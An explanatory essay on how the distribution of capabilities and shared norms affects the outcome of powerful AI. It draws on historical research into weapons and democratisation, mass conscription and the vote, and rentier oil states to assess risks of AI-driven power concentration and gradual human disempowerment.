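# How the spread of capabilities and shared norms shape the outcome of powerful AI

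## What it means for capabilities and norms to be spread

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many people should control it. Some fear that one company or government will control the most capable systems and use them to rule. Others worry more that if too many people have these systems, anyone with a grudge could build a weapon, and rival developers would skimp on their own safety checks. The disagreement raises a more general question about whether outcomes for a society depend on how many people have the ability to act and whether they share rules about using it.

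A capability is something a person, group or state can do. Its spread is how many independent actors hold it and how evenly they hold it. Ten subsidiaries that take orders from one head office, for example, count as one actor.

### Power, capabilities and norms

Having a capability differs from having power, which Stead and Hobbs define in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. They adapt this definition from the German sociologist Max Weber, who wrote of the probability that an actor can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Power is relative because others can resist. If a tenant gets a competent AI legal assistant and the landlord gets a much better one, both can do more than before, but the tenant may still lose more disputes. A technology can therefore make everyone more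 capable and leave most people with less power, so the number of AI users is, on its own, weak evidence of how widely power is spread.

Power is concentrated when a few actors can secure the outcomes they prefer and the rest cannot stop them. Stead and Hobbs call this concentration "extreme" only when one actor or a small group severely disempowers a majority of people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

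Capabilities can be technical, economic or informational. A shopkeeper who can get an AI system to write a stock-keeping program has a technical capability. A bus driver who can disrupt a city by stopping work has an economic one. A resident who can find out what the council spent on a bridge, and judge whether the official account is true, has an informational one. People can have one kind without the others. Factory workers under heavy censorship, for example, may be able to halt production but have no way to learn whether other factories have halted too.

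A shared norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. Queueing is an everyday example. These expectations distinguish a norm from a private conviction. Someone may detest bribery and still pay the clerk, because everybody pays and nobody will think worse of them for it. A norm can therefore weaken quickly without anyone's values changing, if people come to believe that others have stopped following it.

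### Who develops AI, who supplies it and who controls its use

People who call AI "concentrated" often don't distinguish between who develops the models, who supplies them and the computing they run on, and who decides what they do. One company might train a model by itself, several cloud firms might sell it, and a billion people might each use it for a different purpose. AI could then be accurately described as highly concentrated, based on who develops it, or as highly dispersed, based on who decides what it does.

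Dafoe points out in *AI Governance*, an overview chapter for a handbook, that inventing and training a model often takes orders of magnitude more computing than running a copy of it afterwards. High fixed costs favour a few large producers, while low costs per additional user favour selling to nearly everybody. Dafoe observes that a billionaire largely uses the same navigation apps, films and social media as a median earner. He also notes that producers have trouble keeping information to themselves, because employees talk, files leak, and just knowing that something is possible can speed up a competitor.

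Wide use of an AI system gives many people access to it, but not full control, which includes deciding what the system does, who else may use it and whether to withdraw it. In practice, different people hold different parts of that control. Ordinary users choose the tasks, while the developer limits those tasks and can change the model quickly. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who downloads one fully controls that copy, but gains no control over the chips needed to run it for a million customers, or over the next model.

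### Five mechanisms

The spread of capability affects the outcome of powerful AI through five mechanisms. Three are reasons to want many holders, or at least several, and two are reasons to want few.

People have leverage over those who need them. Rulers and firms have depended on ordinary people's work, taxes and military service, and ordinary people have used that dependence to bargain. Stead and Hobbs list labour, market power, a role in the armed forces and cooperation in governance among the sources of this leverage. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, adds in its profile *Extreme power concentration* that governments gain from happier and healthier citizens, who are more productive, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Dafoe writes that technological change over the past two centuries favoured labour and liberal institutions, but arguably only to the extent that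 they complemented the new technology economically and militarily, and that this may not continue. Being needed also gives one person little leverage alone, since a single driver who stays at home loses the job. A strike depends on a norm, because each driver has to expect the others to stay at home and to think badly of anyone who doesn't.

Rivals of similar strength, such as two parties or two states, can check one another because each has a reason to stop the other from taking everything. Stead and Hobbs note that challenges from rival countries and companies have often triggered changes of leadership, and 80,000 Hours is somewhat reassured that most people who are powerful today would lose out if one small group pulled ahead. This check needs only a few strong actors, so it can work in a society where most people have no power. But the rivals may instead decide to divide the gains among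 themselves. A norm helps by marking when the others should act. If every party expects a government that loses an election to leave office, they can all recognize the violation at once when one stays.

Helpers can refuse to take part in a leader's plan. Large undertakings have needed large workforces. 80,000 Hours gives figures of 130,000 people for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, at its peak, and 1.5 million to run Amazon. Whoever leads such an undertaking has to convince those people that it is good, or at least tolerable. Refusal gives them leverage over a particular plan rather than over the general terms of life. Officers who are content with their pay and want nothing more from the state can still refuse to fire on a crowd. Dafoe uses this example and notes that remote and autonomous weapons would let commanders carry out orders without going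 through officers who might object. Norms probably matter more to refusal than to the other checks, since a leader will have picked the helpers for their loyalty. A wavering officer needs some idea of which orders colleagues consider unacceptable, and some confidence that others will refuse too.

The case for fewer holders of a capability begins with the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can carry out a harmful act alone, each additional actor makes the act more likely. Suppose each actor has an independent 1 per cent chance of acting in a given year. With ten actors, the chance that at least one acts is about 10 per cent, and with a hundred it is 63 per cent. Adding actors has the opposite effect when a plan needs all of them to help. If each helper complies with a probability of 90 per cent, a plan that needs ten helpers goes ahead about a third of the time, and one that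 needs a hundred almost never does.

These calculations are crude, especially in assuming that people decide independently, because people who expect others to refuse tend to refuse too. But they show why norms are less effective against harm that one person can do alone. If 99 people in 100 follow a norm against misuse, the one who ignores it may still be able to do the harm. The norm works better if it also leads people to watch for misuse and report it. Biological weapons are the usual example of this kind of harm, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the risk of catastrophic misuse would be much lower if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities.

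How much weight this deserves depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. A program that finds flaws in software helps thieves exploit them, but it also helps the software's owners repair them. If owners repair faster than thieves break in, giving the program to everyone may leave everyone safer. Sharing a recipe for a contagious disease is more dangerous, because one person can release the disease, while protecting the public means reaching millions of people. The balance also depends on timing, since giving defenders a few weeks' head start can make an otherwise dangerous release of a capability harmless. 80,000 Hours thinks wider sharing could let society use AI for defence without raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, provided that developers can safeguard the models well enough, which is a big assumption.

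More competitors can also mean more pressure to cut corners. Dafoe describes how a high-stakes race pushes the parties to cut back on safety, and he extends the point to anything of value that a competitor could give up for an advantage, including privacy and sustainability. A sole developer would escape this pressure. 80,000 Hours agrees but argues that the struggle to become the sole developer could raise the stakes of competition and make powerful actors more willing to take risky bets. A norm among competitors might be a promise to test models before release, which each firm keeps because it expects the others to keep it. Without that expectation, firms would have little reason to keep the promise, since a firm that keeps it alone may lose its customers.

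Different mechanisms can involve different capabilities. Being needed depends mostly on economic capability, while the fear of lone action is mostly about a few dangerous technical capabilities. Refusal and rivalry both require people to know what is going on. Someone could consistently want information spread as widely as possible and the ability to design pathogens limited to almost nobody. An argument for or against "spreading AI" is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies the capability.

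### Broad and targeted attempts to improve the future

Some of the current interest in these questions comes from longtermism, the view that people should give heavy weight to how their actions affect the far future. In his philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path along which humanity's descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He distinguished targeted attempts to affect that path from broad ones. A targeted attempt aims at a fairly specific effect, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth. A broad attempt makes some general improvement and relies on it to bring further benefits that nobody can foresee in detail. His example was better education for talented young people. Improving science, the political system or people's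 moral upbringing would also be broad. He placed teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle, and said that no one knew where along the spectrum the best opportunities lay.

In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Beckstead suggested studying how civilisation had coped with unprecedented challenges in the past. He offered a rough list of what tends to decide the outcome: people's ability to cooperate, their intelligence, their tools and access to information, and their motives. Tools and information are capabilities, while norms bear on cooperation and motives. He also acknowledged that the outcome sometimes depends on a few key actors, such as heads of state or the people running the Manhattan Project, though it is often hard to know beforehand who they will be.

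The argument for broad attempts relies on history. In a passage reproduced in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, Beckstead imagines a reader in 1500 who finds something like a telephone in a novel and wants future people to communicate as well as possible over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would be a waste of time, but becoming a teacher or resisting political and religious threats to science might do some good. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that earlier centuries are a poor guide because most of the existential risk humanity now faces comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. People today can therefore work directly on the source of the danger. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow work.

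Ord's objection has force for AI, which people do not have to imagine from a novel. It is weaker where the danger comes from how people will behave once they have the technology, because that depends on their existing institutions and habits. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) later took the argument in this direction in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, holding that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individual actions or policies, partly because institutions have large, broad and long-lasting effects.

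Beckstead was writing about the general level of capabilities, which leaves open how they should be distributed. Better schooling for the talented could raise that level by making a small number of people much more capable. A society can become more capable on average while fewer people hold the decisive capabilities.

### How power is distributed today

Today's distribution is very unequal, but a few actors are still far from deciding everything. The richest tenth of the world's people receive 53 per cent of global income and the poorest half receive 8 per cent, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's digest of the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. That is a ratio of about 33 to 1 per person. Wealth is even more unequal, and the World Inequality Lab finds that the top 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the bottom half of humanity.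 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections and more than two billion in electoral democracies. It also reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1 per cent.

Few companies develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. The research organisation Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced developers, and open-weight models trail the leaders. Ownership of computing is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count of chips. Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds to just three companies, but on Epoch AI's figures only all five together reach that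 share. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of this hardware and, as Epoch AI notes, depend almost entirely on the large cloud companies for it.

Use, by contrast, is widespread. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but it thinks their share may grow much larger within a few years.

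## Cheap and costly weapons and the growth of democracy

Arguments about who should hold a powerful technology began with weapons, long before AI. Stokes-Avery's *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power* quotes Aristotle, who wrote that more people gained political rights as states grew and their infantry became stronger. Many more men could fight on foot than on horseback, because only the rich could afford to keep a warhorse.

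George Orwell turned this idea into a general rule in *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper essay of October 1945. He wrote that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. But he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

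Orwell's main example was the musket. Almost any country could make one, which he thought had made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle that followed was more complicated, but it was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, by his account, every military invention favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the poor one. He counted five states able to fight a large-scale war in 1939 and three in 1945. He expected the atomic bomb, which he believed only three or four countries could build, to continue the trend. He thought its owners would probably avoid attacking one another and instead threaten people who could not retaliate.

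Orwell wrote that if atomic bombs had been as easy to make as bicycles or alarm clocks, the result might have been barbarism or the end of the centralised police state. His rule is about who gets to govern, so someone could accept it and still want very few people to have the bomb.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave a different reason for expecting cheap weapons to help ordinary people. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that the way a society organises its armed forces shapes its class structure, because it determines who can use violence. In the summary given by Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (2025), he argued that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, which pushed governments to extend political rights, and that this pressure weakened once tanks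 and aircraft made the mass army obsolete.

Orwell thought citizens gain power because they could fight their own government, while Andreski thought they gain it because the government needs them to fight someone else. The two explanations can lead to opposite predictions. During the First World War, governments had artillery, machine guns and aircraft that no crowd could match, so Orwell's explanation implies that people would lose rights. But those governments also needed millions of infantrymen, so Andreski's explanation implies that people would gain rights.

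### Do better weapons keep autocrats in power?

*Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) is the most thorough test of whether weapons affect democracy. It records when each independent state between 1820 and 2010 first used each of 29 weapons, from flintlock muskets to combat helicopters. The work took seven years (University of Copenhagen, *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, 2023).

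Hariri and Wingender measure how well armed a government is by counting these weapons. Within each category, such as small arms or tanks, a government gets one point for the best type it uses and one for each type that this one supersedes. An army with box-magazine rifles, the sixth of seven small arms on the list, gets six points. If it also has automatic machine guns and rifled artillery, worth two points each, its total is ten. Every type has the same weight, and quantities don't matter, so one helicopter squadron counts as much as fifty. They defend this by arguing that armies usually re-equip quickly once they start. Russia, for instance, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and had made two million of them within five years.

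Weapons have spread much faster than wealth. In 2010 the poorest countries had a lower income per head than the richest had in 1820, but on average they had adopted as many of the weapons as the rich countries had in the 1960s, according to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*.

Hariri and Wingender report in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that autocracies with more advanced arms than the median autocracy have also been only half as likely to democratise as others at the same level of income. The difference was largest when resistance movements began. In autocracies with less advanced arms, the start of a resistance movement raised the chance of democratisation a year later by 15 percentage points. In those with more advanced arms, the increase was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

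These comparisons don't show whether the weapons made the difference. Autocrats strong enough to survive without helicopters may also be the ones who can afford them. Hariri and Wingender therefore used an instrument, which is something that changes the suspected cause and has no other connection with the outcome. For example, comparing the wages of people who took a training course with the wages of those who didn't would be a misleading test of whether the course raises wages, because ambitious people are more likely to sign up. If the college admits applicants by lottery, the lottery can serve as an instrument, because winning makes people more likely to take the course and has nothing to do with their ambition.

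Hariri and Wingender used geography as a substitute for random assignment. Governments tend to acquire weapons that nearby countries already have. The researchers therefore predicted each country's arms from what other countries had adopted, giving nearer countries more weight, so that a country 500 kilometres away counts four times as much as one 2,000 kilometres away. Rulers can't choose their neighbours the way they choose how much to spend on their armies. Using these predictions, the researchers estimate that an autocracy with the most advanced arms is about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become a democracy in a given year than one with the least advanced. Over ten years, Scientia reports, the difference is 14 percentage points.

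Geography is a worse instrument than a lottery, though. A neighbour's weapons might affect democracy in other ways, such as by leading to war, and countries close to the main arms producers may also trade more and be richer. Hariri and Wingender checked whether their instrument was related to income, trade, wars or lesser armed disputes, and found no sign of a relationship.

Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis and reproduced the main results. The results largely held when they gave less weight to weapons that a country had adopted long ago, although some became less statistically significant. The results also held when they left out one country, decade or region at a time. The checks on the instrument were less favourable. The instrument should be unrelated to income per head, wars, trade and armed disputes. To test this, they shuffled its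 values at random a thousand times and counted how often chance alone produced a relationship as strong as the real one. This happened once for income per head, 21 times for wars, and never for trade or armed disputes, so by this test the instrument is related to all four.

Sen and colleagues call their test limited because they lacked the computing time to rebuild the instrument for every shuffle. Shuffling also ignores the tendency of neighbouring countries to resemble each other, which can make an accidental pattern look meaningful. Still, Hariri and Wingender's claim that weapons caused the difference depends on the instrument, so the estimate of 1.3 points deserves less confidence than the simpler finding that better-armed autocracies have democratised less often.

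Hariri and Wingender find that among countries with similar incomes, those with better weapons are less democratic. This makes economic development a weaker rival explanation, because richer countries tend to have both better weapons and more people who demand a say in government, so development alone should make well-armed countries more democratic. Hariri and Wingender agree that development matters a great deal, and they combine the two explanations in a companion study, which The Journal of Politics Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* describes. In Western Europe, modern weapons and modern economies arrived together, so citizens gained bargaining power about as fast as rulers gained firepower, but in most other places rulers got modern weapons before the economy modernized.

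Even so, weapons can't be the only explanation. Most of the gap between better-armed and worse-armed autocracies opened up before the Second World War and after 1989, which suggests that something else mattered more during the Cold War.

The results support Orwell's suspicion of modern arms, but they don't test his rule directly, because Hariri and Wingender count rifles as government weapons and don't measure how many civilians own them. Price may also be the wrong thing to look at. Scientia notes that an assault rifle costs the American government only two and a half times what a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century, though it is far deadlier. A tank costs vastly more than a musket, but Hariri and Wingender point out that modern arms do more damage per dollar and per soldier. An autocrat benefits from being able to hold down a large population with a small loyal force, and a cheap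 weapon can make that possible as well as a costly one can if the government has it and the crowd does not.

Cheaper weapons also don't necessarily end up with the public. In *The democratisation of asymmetry*, Burilkov describes how precision-guided missiles, once held only by powerful militaries, have reached militias such as the Houthis in Yemen. The Houthis have been able to disrupt Europe's gas supply despite the presence of several Western warships. This gives them leverage over much richer countries, but Yemenis under Houthi rule still cannot vote freely.

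### Railways, conscription and the vote

Andreski's explanation depends on mass armies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that mainly the railway made such armies possible. Before the railway, armies mostly lived off the land they marched through, which limited their size. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could bring in enough food for millions of men.

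The three researchers compared army sizes in 443 cases, each covering one great power in one year of war. After 1859, when France became the first country to make significant military use of railways, wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger than before. Armies had about 44,000 more soldiers for each extra 1,000 kilometres of track. Most of the 1859 jump disappeared once the researchers accounted for track length, as one would expect if railways caused it. Armies shrank by more than a million after 1970, about when modern cruise missiles arrived. There was no comparable jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the "nation in arms". The two world wars account for much of the overall pattern.

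Onorato and colleagues think that little of the link between railways and large armies arose because governments that wanted large armies built more railways. Their reason is that governments that expected a war tended to nationalise their railways and influence the routes, but with a few exceptions did not lay more track. They have no similar evidence about cruise missiles, and there have been few great-power wars since 1970 from which to judge.

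Truly universal conscription mostly came after the railway too. Many states had drafted men long before, but the rich could usually claim an exemption or pay someone to go in their place. Russia ended these privileges in 1874, and France did so in 1905, after a brief experiment in the 1790s. The main exception was Prussia, which introduced universal service in 1813, though even there the better-off found ways to avoid it.

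This history fits poorly with a rule based on cost. A railway network is expensive, hard to build and fairly easy for a government to control, so by Orwell's test it belongs with the battleship. But railways made ordinary men more valuable to their rulers, who could now use far more of them. Cheap rifles helped too, and Onorato and colleagues accept that the breech-loader made large armies more worthwhile. But in Andreski's argument, what matters about any technology is whether it leads governments to want more people or fewer.

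*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) found that governments were most likely to extend the vote when they were at war and had conscription. It covers a combined 1,371 years in countries where some men still lacked the vote, during which governments extended it to men of another social class 47 times. Without conscription, the estimated chance of an extension was about 1.5 per cent a year in both peace and war. With conscription, it was 2.3 per cent in peacetime, which is not a statistically significant difference, and 11.9 per cent in wartime. At those rates, the chance of at least one extension during a four-year war would be about 40 per cent with conscription and 6 per cent without it.

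The timing of new rights helps to decide between Orwell's and Andreski's explanations. If governments extended rights because they feared armed men, they would have the most to fear just after a war, when the soldiers were home and no longer fighting a foreign enemy. They might then make many kinds of concessions, such as holding free elections or giving up royal control of the cabinet. If they extended rights in exchange for military service, they would do so during the war, and for the people who served. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription was associated with wider male suffrage in wartime, but not with more transitions to democracy after wars. They also found no link between conscription and separate extensions of the vote to women, whom no country in their data conscripted on a large scale. Canada made the exchange unusually explicit in 1917, when it was seeking conscripts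 through an unpopular draft and gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses.

This is fairly good evidence that being needed can win people the vote, although the comparison between war and peace rests on only 47 extensions of the vote. It is much weaker evidence that being needed leads to democracy. Germany let men over 25 vote in 1871, after a war it had fought with conscripts, but its chancellor still answered to the emperor. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and becoming a democracy overall. Democracy may also affect mobilisation. In Onorato and colleagues' data, democracies put a larger share of their population under arms in wartime, by a little over one percentage point, which suggests that people with political rights were more willing to serve or easier to mobilise.

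Shared norms probably played a part in this. Drawing on work by the political scientist Margaret Levi, Onorato and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to serve when they believe everyone else will serve too. A draft that lets the rich buy their way out undermines that belief. The researchers also used literacy as a rough measure of national loyalty, which states tend to instil through schools. More literate countries tended to have larger armies where the railway network was dense, but literacy made little difference to army size where there were few railways. Patriotism may have made men willing to fight well before railways made it possible to feed them all at the front.

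### Will the soldiers fire?

Studies that count weapons don't account for whether the people who hold them will use them. Hariri and Wingender quote the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who complained that nobody knows "why people with guns obey people without them". During the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, the Syrian government used combat helicopters against protesters. Egypt was also well armed and had tanks in Cairo, but the army declined to use them against the crowds, and President Mubarak resigned.

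There is only weak evidence that conscripts, who will soon be civilians again, are more reluctant than professional soldiers to act against other citizens. When part of the French army tried to overthrow Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, conscripts defeated the attempt by refusing to obey. But conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973, and Argentina had several coups while it had conscription. Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription protects democracies from coups in general. They suspect that officers' attitudes matter more than how the army recruits its men. Conscripts may not object to a coup, and those who do will find it hard to coordinate a refusal inside a well-run army.

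Hariri and Wingender's results fit this view. Advanced arms made autocrats safer from every kind of removal except a military coup, since rulers still had to trust the soldiers who operated the weapons.

So soldiers' norms and the quality of their weapons are compatible explanations. The estimate of 1.3 points is an average over armies that would have fired and armies that would have refused. Better weapons make refusal less of a threat, because the ruler needs fewer soldiers and can choose them more carefully. They also reduce the need for taxes, which European rulers once had to obtain by granting representation.

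### Are language models more like rifles or tanks?

In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Jay Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applied Orwell's test to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he thought these models looked like tanks, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to make them. By 2025 he was less sure, because more companies could build models and some models had become small enough to do useful work on a personal computer. He proposed tracking the cost of training a model that people want to use, whether such models can run on local machines, and whether open-source models stay competitive.

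He doesn't think the technology alone determines the outcome. Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to spread forbidden writing, but a manufacturer can make each machine print a hidden mark that identifies which one made a copy. Broadcast television suits a despot, but laws on free speech and independent ownership can prevent a government from controlling it.

AI resembles the rifle in some ways. A trained model is cheap to copy and takes little skill to use, and an open-weight model is easier to smuggle than guns. Training a frontier model is expensive, like building a tank, and so is assembling enough chips to run millions of copies. A chatbot on a company's servers is less like a rifle because the company can monitor how people use it and cut off their access, which a gunmaker can't do after selling a gun. Stanley worries that companies could use this control to filter what people learn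 and to shut some of them out.

Orwell argued that a cheap weapon helps the weak only if there is no answer to it, which is a problem for the more hopeful comparison between AI and such weapons. Someone who runs a model on a laptop against a government with a much better one on a million chips is in the same position as the tenant whose landlord has the better AI lawyer.

If Andreski was right, the cost of AI may matter less than whether it makes people more or less necessary. A government that wanted more rifles in the field had to recruit more people to carry them, and in wartime it sometimes had to offer them the vote. But one person can run many copies of an AI model. If those copies do work that firms and governments now need people to do, most people could have better tools but less bargaining power, even if AI is very cheap.

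## Oil states and governments that need no taxpayers

Some governments already get a large income from oil, which takes few workers to produce once the wells are running, and foreigners often do much of that work. If people gain political influence because their rulers need them, as Andreski argued about soldiers, people in oil states should have less influence than people elsewhere. Oil states are therefore the closest thing we have to a historical test of what might happen to politics if AI did most paid work.

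Research on the subject began with a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, which Smith and Waldner describe in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a government that receives large payments from people, companies or governments abroad. He noted that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, which leaves it freer to ignore them, bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing a slogan of the American Revolution.

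### How oil frees a government from its citizens

A government funded by taxes collects more when its people earn more, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools, roads and courts. Suppose two governments each take in $10 billion a year. The first gets all of it from a tax on earnings, while the second gets $9 billion from oil and $1 billion from a tax on earnings. If better schools raised everyone's earnings by a tenth, the first government would collect another $1 billion a year and the second only $100 million. If improving the schools cost $500 million a year, it would pay for itself in the first country and lose money in the second.

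Taxes also give people a reason to make demands. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015), a review of the research, reports that when undemocratic governments raise taxes or cut subsidies, people often respond by calling for more accountability. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and avoid some of these demands. It can also spend more on public services, and on jobs and favours for people who might otherwise oppose it.

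Ross describes one of the few experiments on this, with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia. A "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor public officials more closely, while a "windfall" treatment did not. Surveys in 15 sub-Saharan African countries similarly found that where resource income was higher, people showed less demand for democracy and thought the government enforced taxes less. These results concern how citizens react to taxes and don't show that the reaction is strong enough to bring down an autocrat. Ross also considers the cross-country evidence for this mechanism somewhat fragile.

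Oil might also protect autocrats in ways that have little to do with taxes. It makes office more lucrative, so a ruler has more reason to fight to stay in power, and it pays for soldiers and secret police. If these explanations are right, a ruler with a huge income from AI could become harder to remove even in a country where everyone still had a job and paid taxes.

### Two accounts of how AI could do the same

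In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could put governments and large companies in the position of an oil state. In their view, powerful actors look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A technology company gives programmers high pay and free meals because it needs their work, and a state educates people because it needs taxpayers. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, neither gets much return on that spending.

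One reply is that some jobs will survive because customers want a human, as most parents probably would for a teacher. Drago and Laine answer that the parents' preference doesn't give anyone a reason to fund the school. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If other governments came to rely on taxing AI companies as heavily as these two rely on oil, this would be a sign that the curse had begun.

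*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments need people for more than tax revenue. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. They also need officials and judges, who use discretion. A judge can read a harsh law narrowly, for example, and a clerk can overlook a missed deadline. Oil money replaces only the taxpayers, so an oil-rich ruler still has to find people to staff the army and the ministries. AI could take over the work of soldiers, police, officials and judges as well, and could help a government predict protests and stop them before they grow.

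The two accounts differ in who or what causes the harm. Drago and Laine fear deliberate choices, such as a finance minister closing schools because AI companies now pay most of the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that whole systems will drift away from human interests without anyone intending it. For example, a ministry might let AI systems draft the budget because they are quicker and rival countries are doing the same. After some years, even the minister might be unable to follow how the ministry arrives at its figures, so the people at the top may lose control along with everyone else. The economy and the state could serve people less and less even if each AI system did exactly what its users asked.

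Drago and Laine want to change the incentives by developing AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, spreading it widely and strengthening democratic institutions. Kulveit and colleagues also want to protect human influence, but they doubt that people can rely on one institution to help them when another fails. For example, if workers lose their wages to AI and the state supports them instead, people who once had leverage over the state now depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

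Both accounts depend on competition. A company that keeps employing people out of kindness may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. Drago and Laine concede that this pressure often works slowly. One reader of their essays objected that people were much more likely to lose control through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. They replied that coups and lobbying would be easier once people had lost their economic role, but acknowledged that their essays mention propaganda only in passing.

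### Does oil really keep autocrats in power?

Ross concludes from the research that oil makes autocracies last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico successfully moved to democracy between 1960 and 2008. A statistical summary of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Other minerals show no consistent pattern. The link could be misleading if autocracies pumped more oil, but Ross points out that investors tend to avoid undemocratic and unstable countries, which should reduce those countries' production. He isn't a neutral judge, since his own 2001 study started much of the statistical debate.

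The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published the best-known challenge in 2011. They argued that oil states may be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia and Portugal, for example, differ in religion, geography and colonial history as well as in how much oil they have. Haber and Menaldo therefore used country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time, so that traits that never change can't affect the result. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no sign that more oil led to less democracy. They also looked separately at each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Only eight became less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 showed the opposite pattern and 26 showed no clear one.

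*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reran the analysis on the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. It found no strong evidence of a curse before then and clear evidence of one afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil countries, or five times the rate when counting only producers of at least $500 of oil per head.

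Andersen and Ross's explanation is that governments didn't receive most of the oil money until the 1970s. Before then, a few large foreign companies controlled the trade and kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the oil or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The timing fits the rentier mechanism well, although Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change.

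They also object to judging oil states only against their own past. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized further and faster. A drug trial without a comparison group has the same problem. If every patient who takes the drug recovers within two weeks, the drug looks effective even if untreated patients recover in one week.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale over five years by about one point if the effect began after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began after 1984. They think these figures are too low for autocracies, because the model also includes democracies, where oil seems to make little difference on average.

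Missing data may explain some of the disagreement. Autocracies publish fewer statistics, and most researchers leave out any observation with a gap in it, so their samples contain too many democracies. Lall's *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* reanalysed seven studies after filling each gap with several plausible values estimated from the rest of the data, then combined the results to account for uncertainty about those values. The reanalysis supported Andersen and Ross, with a curse appearing only since the nationalisations of the 1970s, but undermined the main result of Ross's 2001 study.

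Smith and Waldner doubt that a general curse exists even in the later period. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Most African producers made some progress and then stalled, and Southeast Asian ones split between the two outcomes. Smith and Waldner trace the apparent worldwide pattern to events in the Middle East and North Africa, above all in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that the small states there create survivorship bias, which arises when a sample includes only the cases that lasted. This could happen if, for example, oil helped tiny monarchies stay independent while similar places without oil became part of larger countries and dropped out of the data. When they correct for the bias, they find no evidence of a curse, and they think oil may even have helped some new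 democracies survive.

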